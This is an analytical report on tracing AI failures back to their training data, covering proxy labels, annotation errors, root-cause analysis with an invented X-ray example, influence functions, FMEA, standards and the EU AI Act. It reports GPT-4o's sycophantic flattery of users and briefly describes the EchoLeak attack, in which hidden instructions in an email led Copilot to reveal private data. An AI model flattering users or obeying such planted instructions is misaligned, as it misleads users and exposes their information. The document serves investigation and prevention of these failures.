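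A thumbs-up is a proxy label. It correctly records that a user liked an answer, but people may like answers that are bad for them. In its first statement on GPT-4o's sycophancy, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). A user who enjoys praise for a reckless plan can give the answer a thumbs-up long before learning that the plan was a mistake.

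Before release, OpenAI judged the update partly by the same kind of approval it had used in training. It gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its other tests gave generally good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

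OpenAI's account is valuable because outsiders could not have seen the reward signals, and because the company admits mistakes it had reason to hide. But it is only an early assessment. OpenAI writes that several changes, including changes to memory and the use of newer data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to cause the problem. The company does not report retraining the model without the user ratings, which would have shown how much they mattered. It also describes risks to mental health but does not document anyone the update harmed.

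The company might have prevented the problem by leaving out the ratings or giving them less weight, by testing for sycophancy, or by listening to the testers. User feedback was probably a contributing cause, and in its account the company gives at least as much weight to its failure to catch the result.

### How often the data was to blame

The table compares the six systems.

| Case | Fault in the data | Main evidence about the data | Would better data alone have prevented the harm? |
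|---|---|---|---|
| Health-cost algorithm | Proxy label | Researchers changed the label and retrained | Much of it |
| Predictive policing | Proxy label, coverage gaps and some false records | Models, a simulation and city records | Probably not |
| Uber crash | Possibly a coverage gap | No direct evidence | Unknown |
| Arkansas home care | None found | Errors in the software's rules | No |
| Idaho home care | Coverage gap and outdated costs | A court's findings | Some of it |
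| GPT-4o update | Proxy label | The developer's account | Possibly |

Three of the six cases involved proxy labels, and two (predictive policing and Idaho's home-care program) involved coverage gaps. The Uber crash may also have involved a coverage gap. None of the cases resulted mainly from annotators giving wrong answers. False police records come closest to a plain annotation mistake, but nobody has separated their effect from that of accurate records of biased policing. In every case, people also made decisions that were separate from the data, such as how to use a prediction or whether to release a system.

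Six well-known cases can't show how common each fault is, and plain annotation mistakes are especially hard to find from outside. An outsider can recognise a proxy label mainly by knowing what the model predicts and how an organisation uses the prediction. Obermeyer and colleagues demonstrated this fault by comparing the program's scores with patients' records. But investigators need the developer's training data to trace a failure to wrong labels. Without it, a car hitting a pedestrian because annotators left pedestrians unlabelled could look much like a crash caused by a badly designed detector.

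## Root-cause analysis: tracing a failure back to its data

A court, an accident board, a developer or outside researchers examined each of the six systems in the case reports. For most other AI failures, the only public evidence is a news story. Incident databases collect these stories, but tracing a failure to its data requires records that journalists seldom see.

### What incident databases can show

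The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm or near misses involving AI. In March 2026 it held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, according to figures quoted in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 incidents by how the harm came about. Three of her six mechanisms are intentional: a developer builds a harmful system, a user misuses a harmless one, or an attacker interferes with it. In the other three, the AI fails, its human supervisors fail to correct it, or a working system does harm because of where an organisation uses it. AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. Another 48 were either harm by design or misuse, with too little information to tell which. Some incidents involved more than one mechanism.

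Hoffmann's category of 89 AI failures covers errors, malfunctions, worsening performance and biased output, whatever their cause, so not all 89 are data faults. One of her examples is the Arkansas home-care program, whose known errors were in its programmed rules. Bad data could also have caused incidents in other categories. Voice-recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom as possible cheating. Human reviewers then declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas. Hoffmann treats this as a failure of human oversight, but the software was clearly faulty too, perhaps because of its training data.

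In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) classified 41 incidents by the system's goal, its technology and the likely technical causes of its failure, such as "distributional bias". News reports usually reveal the goal but not the rest, so annotators look up earlier incidents with the same goal and use expert knowledge to infer what probably went wrong. This is a sensible way to form hypotheses, but a wrong guess about one incident can influence how later ones are classified.

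Annotators listed an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident. They marked 51% of all classifications as only "potential". The share was probably higher for the causes, since if every goal was known, about 61% of the other classifications were potential. The average may therefore partly reflect uncertainty, since an annotator who can't tell which of three causes was responsible may list all three.

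Even a correct classification can be too broad to identify a fault. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. The database lists the cause as distributional bias. They argue that with more information, investigators could tell whether instructions to human raters had biased the feedback used in training.

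Reporters can interview an injured person and photograph a damaged car, but the training data usually belongs to a company that has little reason to share it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes information that is unavailable to outsiders from information that nobody can obtain, for example because the developer kept no logs or someone destroyed them. Establishing that the AI caused the harm also requires knowing what would have happened if it had behaved differently, which no record can fully show.

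The databases cannot show how often AI systems fail either. Twenty reported incidents would be alarming among 1,000 systems and much less so among a million, but nobody knows how many systems are in use or how many failures go unreported. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) gives both reasons for not calculating a probability from incident data. It also describes a sample of 72 reliability failures from the database, of which 29 (40%) involved deaths or injuries. That percentage can't be applied to AI failures in general, because harmless ones seldom make the news.

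### Ruling out other explanations

An investigator with access to the system can learn much more. Rooney and Vanden Heuvel's method of root-cause analysis has four steps: collect the evidence, chart the events that led to the problem, identify the root causes and recommend changes. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation* applies this method to unplanned hospitalisations of nursing-home residents. Tracing a failure to training data takes extra steps, because an investigator can't tell from an output which examples the model learned it from.

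This example and its numbers are invented. A hospital uses a program that estimates the probability of a fracture from a wrist X-ray and alerts the doctor if the probability is above 30%. The program estimates 12% for a nine-year-old girl, and the doctor sends her home. She later needs surgery because she had a fracture at the growth plate, the strip of cartilage near the end of a child's bone where the bone lengthens. On an X-ray, a healthy growth plate is a dark line that can look like a crack.

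The investigators save the original image, the version of the program and its settings. They run the X-ray again and get the same 12%, so they can reproduce the failure. Then they search the hospital's records for similar cases, using later scans and follow-up visits to check who had a fracture. Over two years, the program missed 85 of 100 growth-plate fractures but only 32 of 400 other wrist fractures in children. One miss could have been bad luck, but after 85, the program seems to have a problem with this kind of fracture.

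Before they blame the data, the investigators test the other explanations.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray machine | Compare the hospital's three machines, and have two radiologists read the girl's X-ray | Similar miss rates on all three; both radiologists see the fracture |
| Image software | Give the model the original image instead of the hospital's compressed copy | The estimate rises from 12% to 13% |
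| Alert threshold | Lower it from 30% to 10% | The program flags the girl's X-ray, but also 31% of healthy wrists instead of 6% |
| Doctor | Have ten other doctors read the X-ray without the program | Seven find the fracture |

These tests make the machine and the image software unlikely causes. A lower threshold would have caught this fracture, but few hospitals would accept alerts for nearly a third of healthy wrists. The doctor's reading may well have contributed to the harm, since most of the other doctors saw the fracture. Doctors at the hospital had also found 60 of the 85 fractures that the program missed, but they sent the other 25 patients home untreated.

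Next, the investigators look at the 4,000 children's X-rays labeled "no fracture" in the training set of 40,000 wrist X-rays. Two radiologists who cannot see the labels read a random sample of 300 of these and find growth-plate fractures in 24, or 8%. If the sample is typical, about 320 of the 4,000 have such a fracture. Annotators correctly labeled only 80 other growth-plate fractures in the training set, so they missed about 320 out of 400, or 80%.

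According to the theory of label noise, if annotators miss 80% of growth-plate fractures and mark none that aren't there, a model trained on these labels would learn 0.2 times the true probability of a fracture. Even a certain fracture would get only 20%, which is below the threshold. The girl's 12% corresponds to a true probability of 60%. The prediction fits the failure well, but it doesn't prove that the labels caused it.

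### Estimating which examples drove the output

In a dataset with billions of examples, investigators may not know where to look. Influence functions are a way of estimating how a model's output would have changed if a particular example had been missing from its training. Measuring this directly would take a separate retraining for every example, so the method replaces the retraining with a calculation. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the usual formula, which in simpler notation is:

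influence of example z on output q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient for the example z, a list of numbers that shows how changing each of the model's parameters would change the loss on z, and g(q) is the equivalent list for the output q. H is the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the total loss curves as the parameters move away from their trained values. To explain a wrong output, investigators can treat it as the right answer when they calculate g(q). Examples with high scores are then estimated to have pushed the model towards the mistake.

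A made-up model with two parameters shows why the curvature matters. Suppose the output's gradient is (2, 1), and two training examples have gradients (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Without H, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives scores of 3 and −1, so the second example seems to have worked against the output. If the loss curves four times as sharply for the first parameter, with values of 4 and 1 in H, the first product in each score is divided by 4, and the scores become 1.5 and 0.5. The second example now seems to have supported the output, so a poor estimate of the curvature can reverse the finding.

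For a model with a billion parameters, the full table of curvature values would have a billion times a billion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations, and some leave out the curvature. The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop before that. Random choices during training can change the result of removing an example.

The formula also scores examples one at a time, and Sindlinger and colleagues cite research showing that it can miss the effect of a group. This weakness matters especially for systematic annotation errors. If 320 X-rays contain the same error, removing one changes little because the model still learns the error from the other 319. The wrong labels may therefore each get a low score even if together they caused the failure.

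Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on small language models. They trained one model on the full data and another on the same data without any of the sentences they could find with a certain grammatical feature, such as "himself" or "herself" referring back to the subject. They then chose test questions that only the first model got right, so the removed sentences had probably taught it the answer. A good method should rank those sentences among the ten most influential.

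With the largest training set, up to 86% of the best method's top ten sentences had the right feature for phrases such as "there are few cars". That share was at most 51% for two other features and at most 30% for "himself" and "herself", where an ordinary keyword search was right every time. For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, it was at most 35%, though many of the other sentences were related to the answer. For example, the top ten for a fact about Paris and France often included sentences that mentioned Paris but not France.

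These scores came from comparing each example's influence on the right answer with its influence on a wrong one. Without this comparison, the method did not work well for two of the four grammatical features. Accident investigators often know what the right output would have been, so they can make the same comparison. But Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and their models were far smaller than current commercial ones. They warn that influence functions could lead people to blame or remove the wrong data.

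Different methods can also point to different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. A company could do this to clear its own dataset, so investigators should choose their methods before they see any results.

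Suppose the investigators in the fracture case list the 100 X-rays that most supported the answer "no fracture". Unlabelled growth-plate fractures make up 58 of them, although they are less than 1% of the training set. Another 27 show healthy growth plates with correct labels. Those 27 also pushed the model towards its mistake, but deleting them could make it misread healthy growth plates as fractures. The list therefore helps the investigators choose which labels to check, but they still need to retrain the model to find out whether the wrong labels mattered.

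### Correcting the labels and retraining

To find all the wrong labels, two radiologists read each of the 4,000 X-rays. At two minutes per reading, this takes about 267 hours in total. They find 320 growth-plate fractures, as the sample had suggested.

The investigators then train five models on the original labels and five on the corrected ones, starting each from different random values. They need several of each because two models trained on identical data can give different answers for the same X-ray. They also train five models without the 320 X-rays, to see whether the wrong labels caused the failure or the model had too few correct examples.

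| Training data | Models that flag the girl's X-ray | Growth-plate fractures missed (of 100) | Healthy wrists flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0 of 5 | 83–87 | 6% |
| 320 labels corrected | 5 of 5 | 10–14 | 7% |
| 320 X-rays deleted | 4 of 5 | 24–31 | 7% |

Correcting the wrong labels removes most of the misses without adding many false alarms. Deleting the mislabeled X-rays works nearly as well, even though it leaves only 80 examples of growth-plate fractures, so the wrong labels caused most of the misses. If correction had helped but deletion had barely helped, a shortage of correct examples would have been the better explanation.

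The investigators can now conclude that the wrong labels probably caused the program to miss the girl's fracture. They cannot be certain that the labels caused her surgery, because the doctor might have ignored an alert or the injury might have needed surgery anyway.

This test is much harder to run on large language models. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used retraining to check whether influence functions had found the sentences that taught a model grammar. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, removing the most influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. This is good evidence that the scores contain real information about causes. But the retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours for training sets of at most about 100 million words or parts of words, and commercial models train on vastly more text.

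Investigators of a large model may have to settle for repeating only its last stage of training, such as fine-tuning, or running the test on a smaller model. Either would give weaker evidence than repeating the full training, because a fault from pretraining would survive a repeat of fine-tuning, and a small model may not learn the same things as a large one.

### Asking why the labels were wrong

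Correcting 320 labels repairs one dataset, but the next one will have the same errors if their source remains. Investigators therefore need to keep asking "why?", as NASA advises. The best-known version of this technique is the "5 whys". Card (2016) points out in *The problem with '5 whys'* that its popularity in healthcare is not based on evidence that it works. A plausible answer to "why?" is only a hypothesis, so investigators should test it where they can.

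In the fracture case, the annotators had followed a written instruction: "Do not mark dark lines near the ends of children's bones. These are growth plates." The developer had added it after annotators marked many healthy growth plates as fractures. The instruction corrected that error but led annotators to ignore real fractures in the same place.

The investigators test this explanation with 20 annotators from the same company who have not seen the X-rays before. They randomly give ten the old instruction and ten a new one that shows how a fractured growth plate differs from a healthy one. The first group leaves 79% of the growth-plate fractures unmarked, and the second leaves 17%. Carelessness cannot explain most of the errors, since annotators with the new instruction make far fewer.

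The developer's tests had not revealed the fault because the people who labelled the test set had followed the same instruction. Nobody with experience of children's fractures had read the instruction. A specialist could have checked it in minutes, so the cause was preventable. The instruction and the decision to use it without a specialist's review are therefore better candidates for root causes than the 320 individual mistakes.

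### The records an investigation needs

Investigators can trace a failure back to its data only if the developer has kept the old labels, the instructions and the exact version of the model. Ezell and colleagues set out what to keep for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers. Their framework groups possible causes into three types, which describe the same failure in different ways and can suggest different fixes.

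| Type of cause | Examples | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System | Misleading training data, biased feedback, faulty code around the model | Documentation, and logs of changes to data, training methods and code |
| Context | A vague request, a broken tool, a web page with hidden instructions | Users' requests, retrieved pages, tool versions and errors |
| "Cognitive" error | Overlooking information, misinterpreting it, choosing a bad plan | The model's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

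"Cognitive" here describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind. A cognitive error is the type closest to the harm, and it usually has causes of the other two types. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, for example, its written reasoning may show that it misread an invoice. Investigators would then have to find out whether the invoice was unclear or the agent had trained on wrongly labelled ones. The written reasoning can help, but it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

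Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private information. Public accounts describe the attack but not how the model handled the email. The model may have failed to recognise the instructions as malicious, or recognised that they were and followed them anyway. Better training data might help in either case, but so might a filter that keeps such emails from the model.

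They recommend that developers record the training data, feedback and learning methods used for each new version of a model. They do not list raters' instructions separately, although their example of biased feedback shows why investigators would need them. To trace an annotation error, investigators would also need to know who labelled each example, when they labelled it, how much time they had and which version of the instructions they were given.

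Companies often delete records of how people used a system long before an investigation begins. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept requests and answers for 30 days by default, and some business customers could arrange for it to store none. Deleting records protects privacy, but the developers Sambasivan's team interviewed said data problems could take two or three years to appear. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an incident is more likely or would be more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions.

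How people report incidents also affects what investigators look for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed OECD form on which people can state whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and describe failures in the data, the model and the wider system separately. A hospital can use the form to report that its program missed a fracture, but it can't describe a fault in labels it has never seen.

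### Is there such a thing as a root cause?

Some safety researchers think searching for a root cause is a mistake. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objects to treating an accident as a row of falling dominoes that leads back to one cause. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on her method of accident analysis, *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, warns that belief in a root cause creates "an illusion of control". Investigators usually blame an operator or a broken part and ignore management. The organisation then fixes the symptom, and the same accident happens again.

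Slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, explain why operators are easy to blame. Almost every accident involves something an operator did, so investigators can nearly always choose that as the cause. Annotators are just as easy to blame, because every wrong label was applied by someone. In the fracture case, investigators who stopped at "the annotators missed 320 fractures" would probably recommend more annotator training, and the faulty instruction would stay in use.

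*The Reasons for Accidents*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives Leveson's example of American railway workers who coupled trains by hand. In one seven-year period in the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 of them died doing this and 170,000 were disabled. Managers blamed the workers' mistakes, but the death rate fell when the government banned coupling by hand.

Hospitals have used root cause analysis for decades, and their experience is not encouraging. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) calls it a promising method that healthcare adopted without adapting it enough, questions the quality of many analyses, and warns that politics can distort them. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* cites research finding that hospitals most often responded with training and reminders of existing policy, and rarely redesigned the process that had failed. The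 method's name suggests a single cause, and *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of investigations in mental health services, reports that the main criticism of the method is that it oversimplifies causes.

Commercial interests could distort an investigation of an AI system in a similar way. In the fracture case, the developer would prefer to blame the doctor, who could have seen the fracture without help. The hospital would prefer to blame the labels, because that would draw attention away from its decision to let doctors rely on the program. Each could support its explanation with true facts, so neither should control the investigation alone.

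Defenders of root cause analysis reply that the method does not require a single cause. The nursing-home study assumes that several causes together produce a serious event, and NASA's guidance also expects an accident to have several root causes. *Root Cause?* (Mira Solves, Carrillo and colleagues, 2019) accepts that many healthcare incidents have no single cause but argues that analysing the causes can still reduce harm. It is a short letter, and *Rebuilding trust in just culture* notes that researchers have not rigorously studied whether the method works.

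The railway example supports both the objection and this reply. Workers' mistakes probably contributed to many of the deaths, but the ban could save lives without eliminating those mistakes. Similarly, correcting the fracture labels is worthwhile even if doctors should also have read the X-rays more carefully. Critics are right that investigators often stop too early and choose a convenient cause. That is a good reason to test several causes, but some of them may still be worth removing.

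When a harm has several causes, investigators cannot assign each cause a separate share of it. Suppose the models trained on corrected labels would have flagged the fractures of 21 of the 25 patients who were sent home, and doctors would have acted on every alert. Suppose also that a second reading of every X-ray by a radiologist would have found 20 of the fractures. These figures add up to 41, more than the number of patients, because at least 16 patients would have benefited from either change. Better labels could have led to treatment for 84% of these patients, but this does not mean that everything else was responsible for only 16% of the harm.

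## Using the findings in risk assessment, mitigation and law

Developers can decide which causes of a harm to deal with first, even though investigators cannot determine exactly how much each one contributed. If an investigation traces wrong labels to a faulty instruction, for example, the developer can add that cause to its risk assessments and check other systems for it.

### Ranking labelling faults

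Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a common way to rank faults. A team lists the ways a process can fail and scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Traditionally, the team multiplies the three scores and starts with the failure that has the highest product. For annotation, the team could begin with the list of 18 error types. Saeeda and colleagues report that practitioners also found this list useful for tracing causes, reviewing suppliers and improving guidelines.

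Suppose a carmaker assesses three faults in the training labels of a detector for city streets. The scores are invented.

| Labelling fault | Possible effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mix-ups between cars, vans and trucks | The car slightly misjudges how a vehicle will move | 4 | 9 | 3 | 108 |
| Pedestrians left unlabelled at night | The car does not brake for a person | 10 | 5 | 8 | 400 |
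| A class list that is older than electric scooters | The car expects a scooter rider to move at walking pace | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |

Confusion between cars, vans and trucks is the most common fault but ranks last, because a second annotator will catch many of these errors and random ones tend to cancel out in training. The unlabelled pedestrians score 8 for difficulty of detection because the same people labelled the test set and missed the same kind of pedestrian. The scooters score 9 because annotators using the old list will all label the rider as a pedestrian, so their labels will agree perfectly.

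The scores depend on the quality of the evidence behind them. An audit can show how often a labelling fault occurs in the dataset, and retraining on corrected labels can show how much the fault changes the model's output. The team also has to consider how often the car will encounter the kind of scene that was mislabelled. One research engineer told Saeeda and colleagues that most datasets capture sunny conditions and that models struggle in rain or at night. Such a dataset may contain few unlabelled night-time pedestrians because it contains few night-time images, but a taxi that works nights would still encounter pedestrians often.

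### Why carmakers stopped multiplying the scores

The main objection to multiplying the scores is that they are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad.

Multiplying the scores can put faults in the wrong order. Suppose the carmaker builds a new night-time test, with independent labels, that would almost certainly reveal the missed pedestrians. The score for difficulty of detection falls from 8 to 2, which reduces the product from 400 to 100, below the 108 for vehicle mix-ups. The team would now correct the van and truck labels first, even though the pedestrian labels in the training data are as bad as before. Very different risks can also tie, because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products.

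In 2019, the American and German car industry associations AIAG and VDA published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the product with an "action priority". The team looks up its three scores in a table, which gives a priority of high, medium or low. The table gives most weight to severity, then to frequency, then to detection. In the example, the vehicle mix-ups and the scooters both get a medium priority. The priority of the unlabelled pedestrians depends on what the carmaker has done about them:

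| Change made | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 8 | 400 | High |
| New test only | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | High |
| Corrected labels only | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 | High |
| Both | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | Low |

The priority falls only after the carmaker corrects the labels and builds a test that could reveal any remaining errors. This is sensible for a fault that can kill someone, but the table still depends on the same rough scores, and a low priority doesn't mean the car is safe.

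Neither version deals well with faults that are dangerous mainly in combination. For example, a team that scored the Uber software's unstable classifications and its loss of earlier positions separately might have thought both were minor.

### Lists of known causes

A team can only score the faults it has thought of, so researchers have drawn up lists of known causes. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) lists 24 "AI hazards", its term for root causes that stop a system from working as intended. It assigns each hazard to one or more stages of a system's life: scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, and monitoring and maintenance.

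At each stage, the team selects the hazards that apply and records why it left out the others. For each hazard, it chooses a way to measure it and a limit it will accept. If the hazard exceeds the limit, the team treats it, measures again, and checks that the treatment has not made something else worse. For instance, training a model to cope with noisy inputs can lower its overall accuracy. If the team can't bring a hazard within its limit, it has to warn the developer and add other safeguards.

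Schnitzer and colleagues list "incorrect data labels" as their eleventh hazard. They assign it only to data collection and preparation, and class it as technical, meaning that a team can measure and treat it with quantitative methods. This encourages developers to check labels early, but the classification is too narrow. Many wrong labels come from vague instructions or short deadlines, which are organisational problems. Wrong labels in a test set also cause harm later, during evaluation. A proxy label such as the cost of care isn't incorrect, so a team that took the list literally could overlook it. The closest entry is probably "lack of data understanding".

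There is little evidence that the method works. Schnitzer and colleagues applied it to a neural network for detecting a kind of electrical fault that can start wildfires. They simulated the process by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert for a total of four hours, and worked through four hazards. This illustrates how a team could use the method, but they did not measure whether it made the network safer. Incorrect labels were not among the four hazards, though they would have been a natural choice because even specialists find these faults hard to identify.

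Abrecht and colleagues list 14 safety concerns for neural networks in automated driving, including insufficient labelling quality. They apply this concern to labels from every source, including sensors and software. They don't expect perfect labels, and they note that a little label noise in training may even help a network cope with new cases.

Their list separates concerns by origin so that the right team can deal with each. Unlabelled pedestrians are a data preparation problem, which the dataset's managers can correct. The arrival of electric scooters is a change in the outside world, so the carmaker needs a way to notice it after release.

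### What technical standards require

ISO 21448 is a car safety standard that covers cases where nothing has broken but a function, such as perception, is not good enough for the situation. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 requires developers to check that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires them to monitor cars on the road to test that assessment and find new risks.

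ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It applies the usual steps of safety engineering to datasets. Developers specify what a dataset must contain, analyse how faults in it could affect safety, check the finished dataset against the specification, and maintain it. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning in any industry. It includes measures such as accuracy and completeness, requirements for managing data quality, and a process framework that covers labelling.

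These standards do not set one maximum share of wrong labels for all systems. This is reasonable because the pattern of errors can matter more than their number, but it means developers must choose and justify their own limits. A certificate of compliance is therefore mainly evidence of a careful process, and an auditor still has to check whether the limit was strict enough for the errors that matter most.

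### Matching controls to causes

A control works only against certain causes, so a developer who knows why the labels were wrong can avoid paying for the wrong remedy.

| Cause | Suitable control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vague or mistaken instructions | Clearer guidelines and a pilot round | Annotators may agree on a wrong rule |
| Rare or difficult cases with severe consequences | Specialist review | Specialists are scarce and can make mistakes too |
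| The same faults in training and test labels | An independently labelled test set | It is expensive and loses value with repeated use |
| Information lost between companies | Documentation | It records errors without preventing them |
| New objects or changed conditions | Monitoring and an updated class list | The system may do harm before anyone notices |
| A proxy label | A label closer to the real aim | A better label may not exist |
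| Individual cases the model is unsure about | Abstention | It relies on correct labels to set the threshold |

In a pilot round, several annotators label the same few hundred images before the main work begins. The people who wrote the guidelines then discuss disagreements with the annotators and revise the guidelines. A specialist should also check some labels on which everyone agreed, because annotators can agree on a wrong label, as those in the wrist X-ray example would have.

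The pilot images should deliberately include rare cases. If scooters appear in one image out of 500, a random sample of 200 images has a 67% chance of containing none.

Specialists can't check everything, so developers have to choose what to send them. Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, propose sending them images that are ambiguous, unfamiliar or high-risk. Specialists can also suggest changes to the class list, which most projects fix at the start. Cook and Klawa, who both work in data labelling, would label an image x only if:

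ΔPerf(x) / C(x) > τ

Here ΔPerf(x) is the expected improvement in the model, C(x) is the cost of the label, and τ is the lowest return the developer will accept. In their example, a specialist's time is worth spending on a rare surveillance aircraft partly hidden on a desert airstrip, but not on a well-lit airliner that the model already recognises.

The estimate of improvement is the weak point because it relies partly on the model's uncertainty and its disagreements with annotators. If the model has learned to ignore pedestrians at night, neither would flag a night image in which annotators missed a pedestrian.

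FMEA's severity scores can help specialists choose which images to check. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 images has 1,000 unlabelled pedestrians, 900 of them in its 10,000 night-time images, and specialists have time to check 5,000 images. A random selection from the whole dataset would contain about 50 of the unlabelled pedestrians, while one from the night-time images alone would contain about 450.

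Specialist review improves the training labels, but the developer still needs a trustworthy test. New annotators do not make a test set independent if they follow the old instructions or work from the same dark photographs. The test images must also be independent of the training images. Abrecht and colleagues warn that a test can become unreliable when nearly identical frames from one video end up in both sets. The Cityscapes driving dataset avoids this kind of overlap by keeping all the images from each city in one set. Developers also learn something about a hidden test set each time they receive a score, so they should not use a safety test to check daily progress.

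Documentation mainly helps investigators, but it can also prevent errors when companies share instructions, known faults and changes to the class list along with the data.

Schnitzer and colleagues suggest monitoring a system by regularly comparing a sample of the data it receives in use with its training data. This could reveal that scooters have become common, but not the unlabelled pedestrians, because the night-time streets look the same as they did in training and only the labels were wrong. To find that fault, the carmaker would have to compare the detector's output with what was on the road, for example by checking recordings of sudden braking against thermal camera footage.

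### Letting a system decline to answer

A system can also abstain on uncertain cases. It gives each case an uncertainty score, answers if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise leaves the case to a person.

The developer sets the threshold using a separate set of labelled examples, called the calibration set. A common method is to choose the threshold that lets the system answer the most cases while keeping its error rate on those cases below a limit, such as 10%, with 95% confidence. Meeting a 10% limit with that confidence takes at least 29 answers, even if all are correct, because a system that is wrong 10% of the time has a 5.2% chance of getting 28 answers in a row right and a 4.7% chance of getting 29 right.

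In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some calibration labels are wrong. They ran Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on multiple-choice science questions. They changed labels at random only in the calibration set, so the model stayed the same.

| Wrong calibration labels | Questions answered | Errors among the answers | Trials that broke the 10% limit |
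|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

With 10% of the labels wrong, the share of questions answered fell from 0.849 to 0.085, but the model stayed within the risk limit in all 500 trials. The share fell so far because even a model that never made a mistake would appear to be wrong 10% of the time, so a threshold could pass only if the sample happened to contain unusually few wrong labels.

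With correct labels, the limit failed in 11% of trials, more than the 5% the method is meant to allow. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. The search may also have contributed, because they tried 100 thresholds on the same questions and each could pass by luck. The figures for correct labels match those for the standard method with a single threshold, not the paper's more cautious method, which answered only 47.8% of questions.

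Average error can also exceed its limit if the mix of cases changes. When Salem and colleagues raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half, average error exceeded the limit in 47% of trials with a single threshold. Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions prevented this. By the same reasoning, a detector whose threshold was set mainly on daytime images could exceed its error limit at night.

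*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) reports that random label errors had a similar effect with a model that describes images. Its method removes statements that are likely to be false and withholds the whole response if none remain. With correct calibration labels, it withheld 25% of responses. With 15% of the labels randomly wrong, it withheld 77%, and the average share of false statements remained far below the limit.

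They warn that systematic errors could instead lead the method to choose too permissive a threshold, though they did not test this. Suppose a detector's confident reports of an empty road are wrong 15% of the time at night, but the annotators of the calibration set overlook two-thirds of the people it misses. The measured error rate is 5%, so the detector passes a 10% limit and keeps answering. Its actual error rate on the road exceeds the limit, while the developer's records show that it complied.

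Random errors in calibration labels therefore tend to make a system refuse too often, while systematic errors can make it answer when it should not. Salem and colleagues consider excessive refusal the better way to fail, and it usually is for a medical program with a doctor available. But a car in moving traffic can't decline to decide, so it needs a safe alternative, such as slowing down. A system that refuses nine cases out of ten may also hand so much work back to people that they make more mistakes.

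### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess it. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review mentions employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these uses. A developer can argue that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, but must document its reasons.

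The Act's data rules apply to cars only indirectly, so they would not directly cover the pedestrian detector in the FMEA example. Carmakers have to meet corresponding requirements only after lawmakers write them into the separate rules for vehicles.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets the standard for training, validation and test data in high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. Developers must also manage how they collect, label and clean the data, look for gaps, and state their assumptions about what it is supposed to measure. This last duty is important for proxy labels, because the developer of a program like the American health-cost algorithm would have to explain why cost is a suitable measure of illness, even if every bill was accurate.

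The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, required data to be "free of errors". Critics objected that no large dataset could meet that standard, and the audits of well-known datasets support them. Lawmakers then added "to the best extent possible", but developers cannot tell in advance how much checking that requires. A company that skipped a second check of its labels could argue that it had done everything possible within its budget. The word "errors" is also hard to apply where careful annotators disagree.

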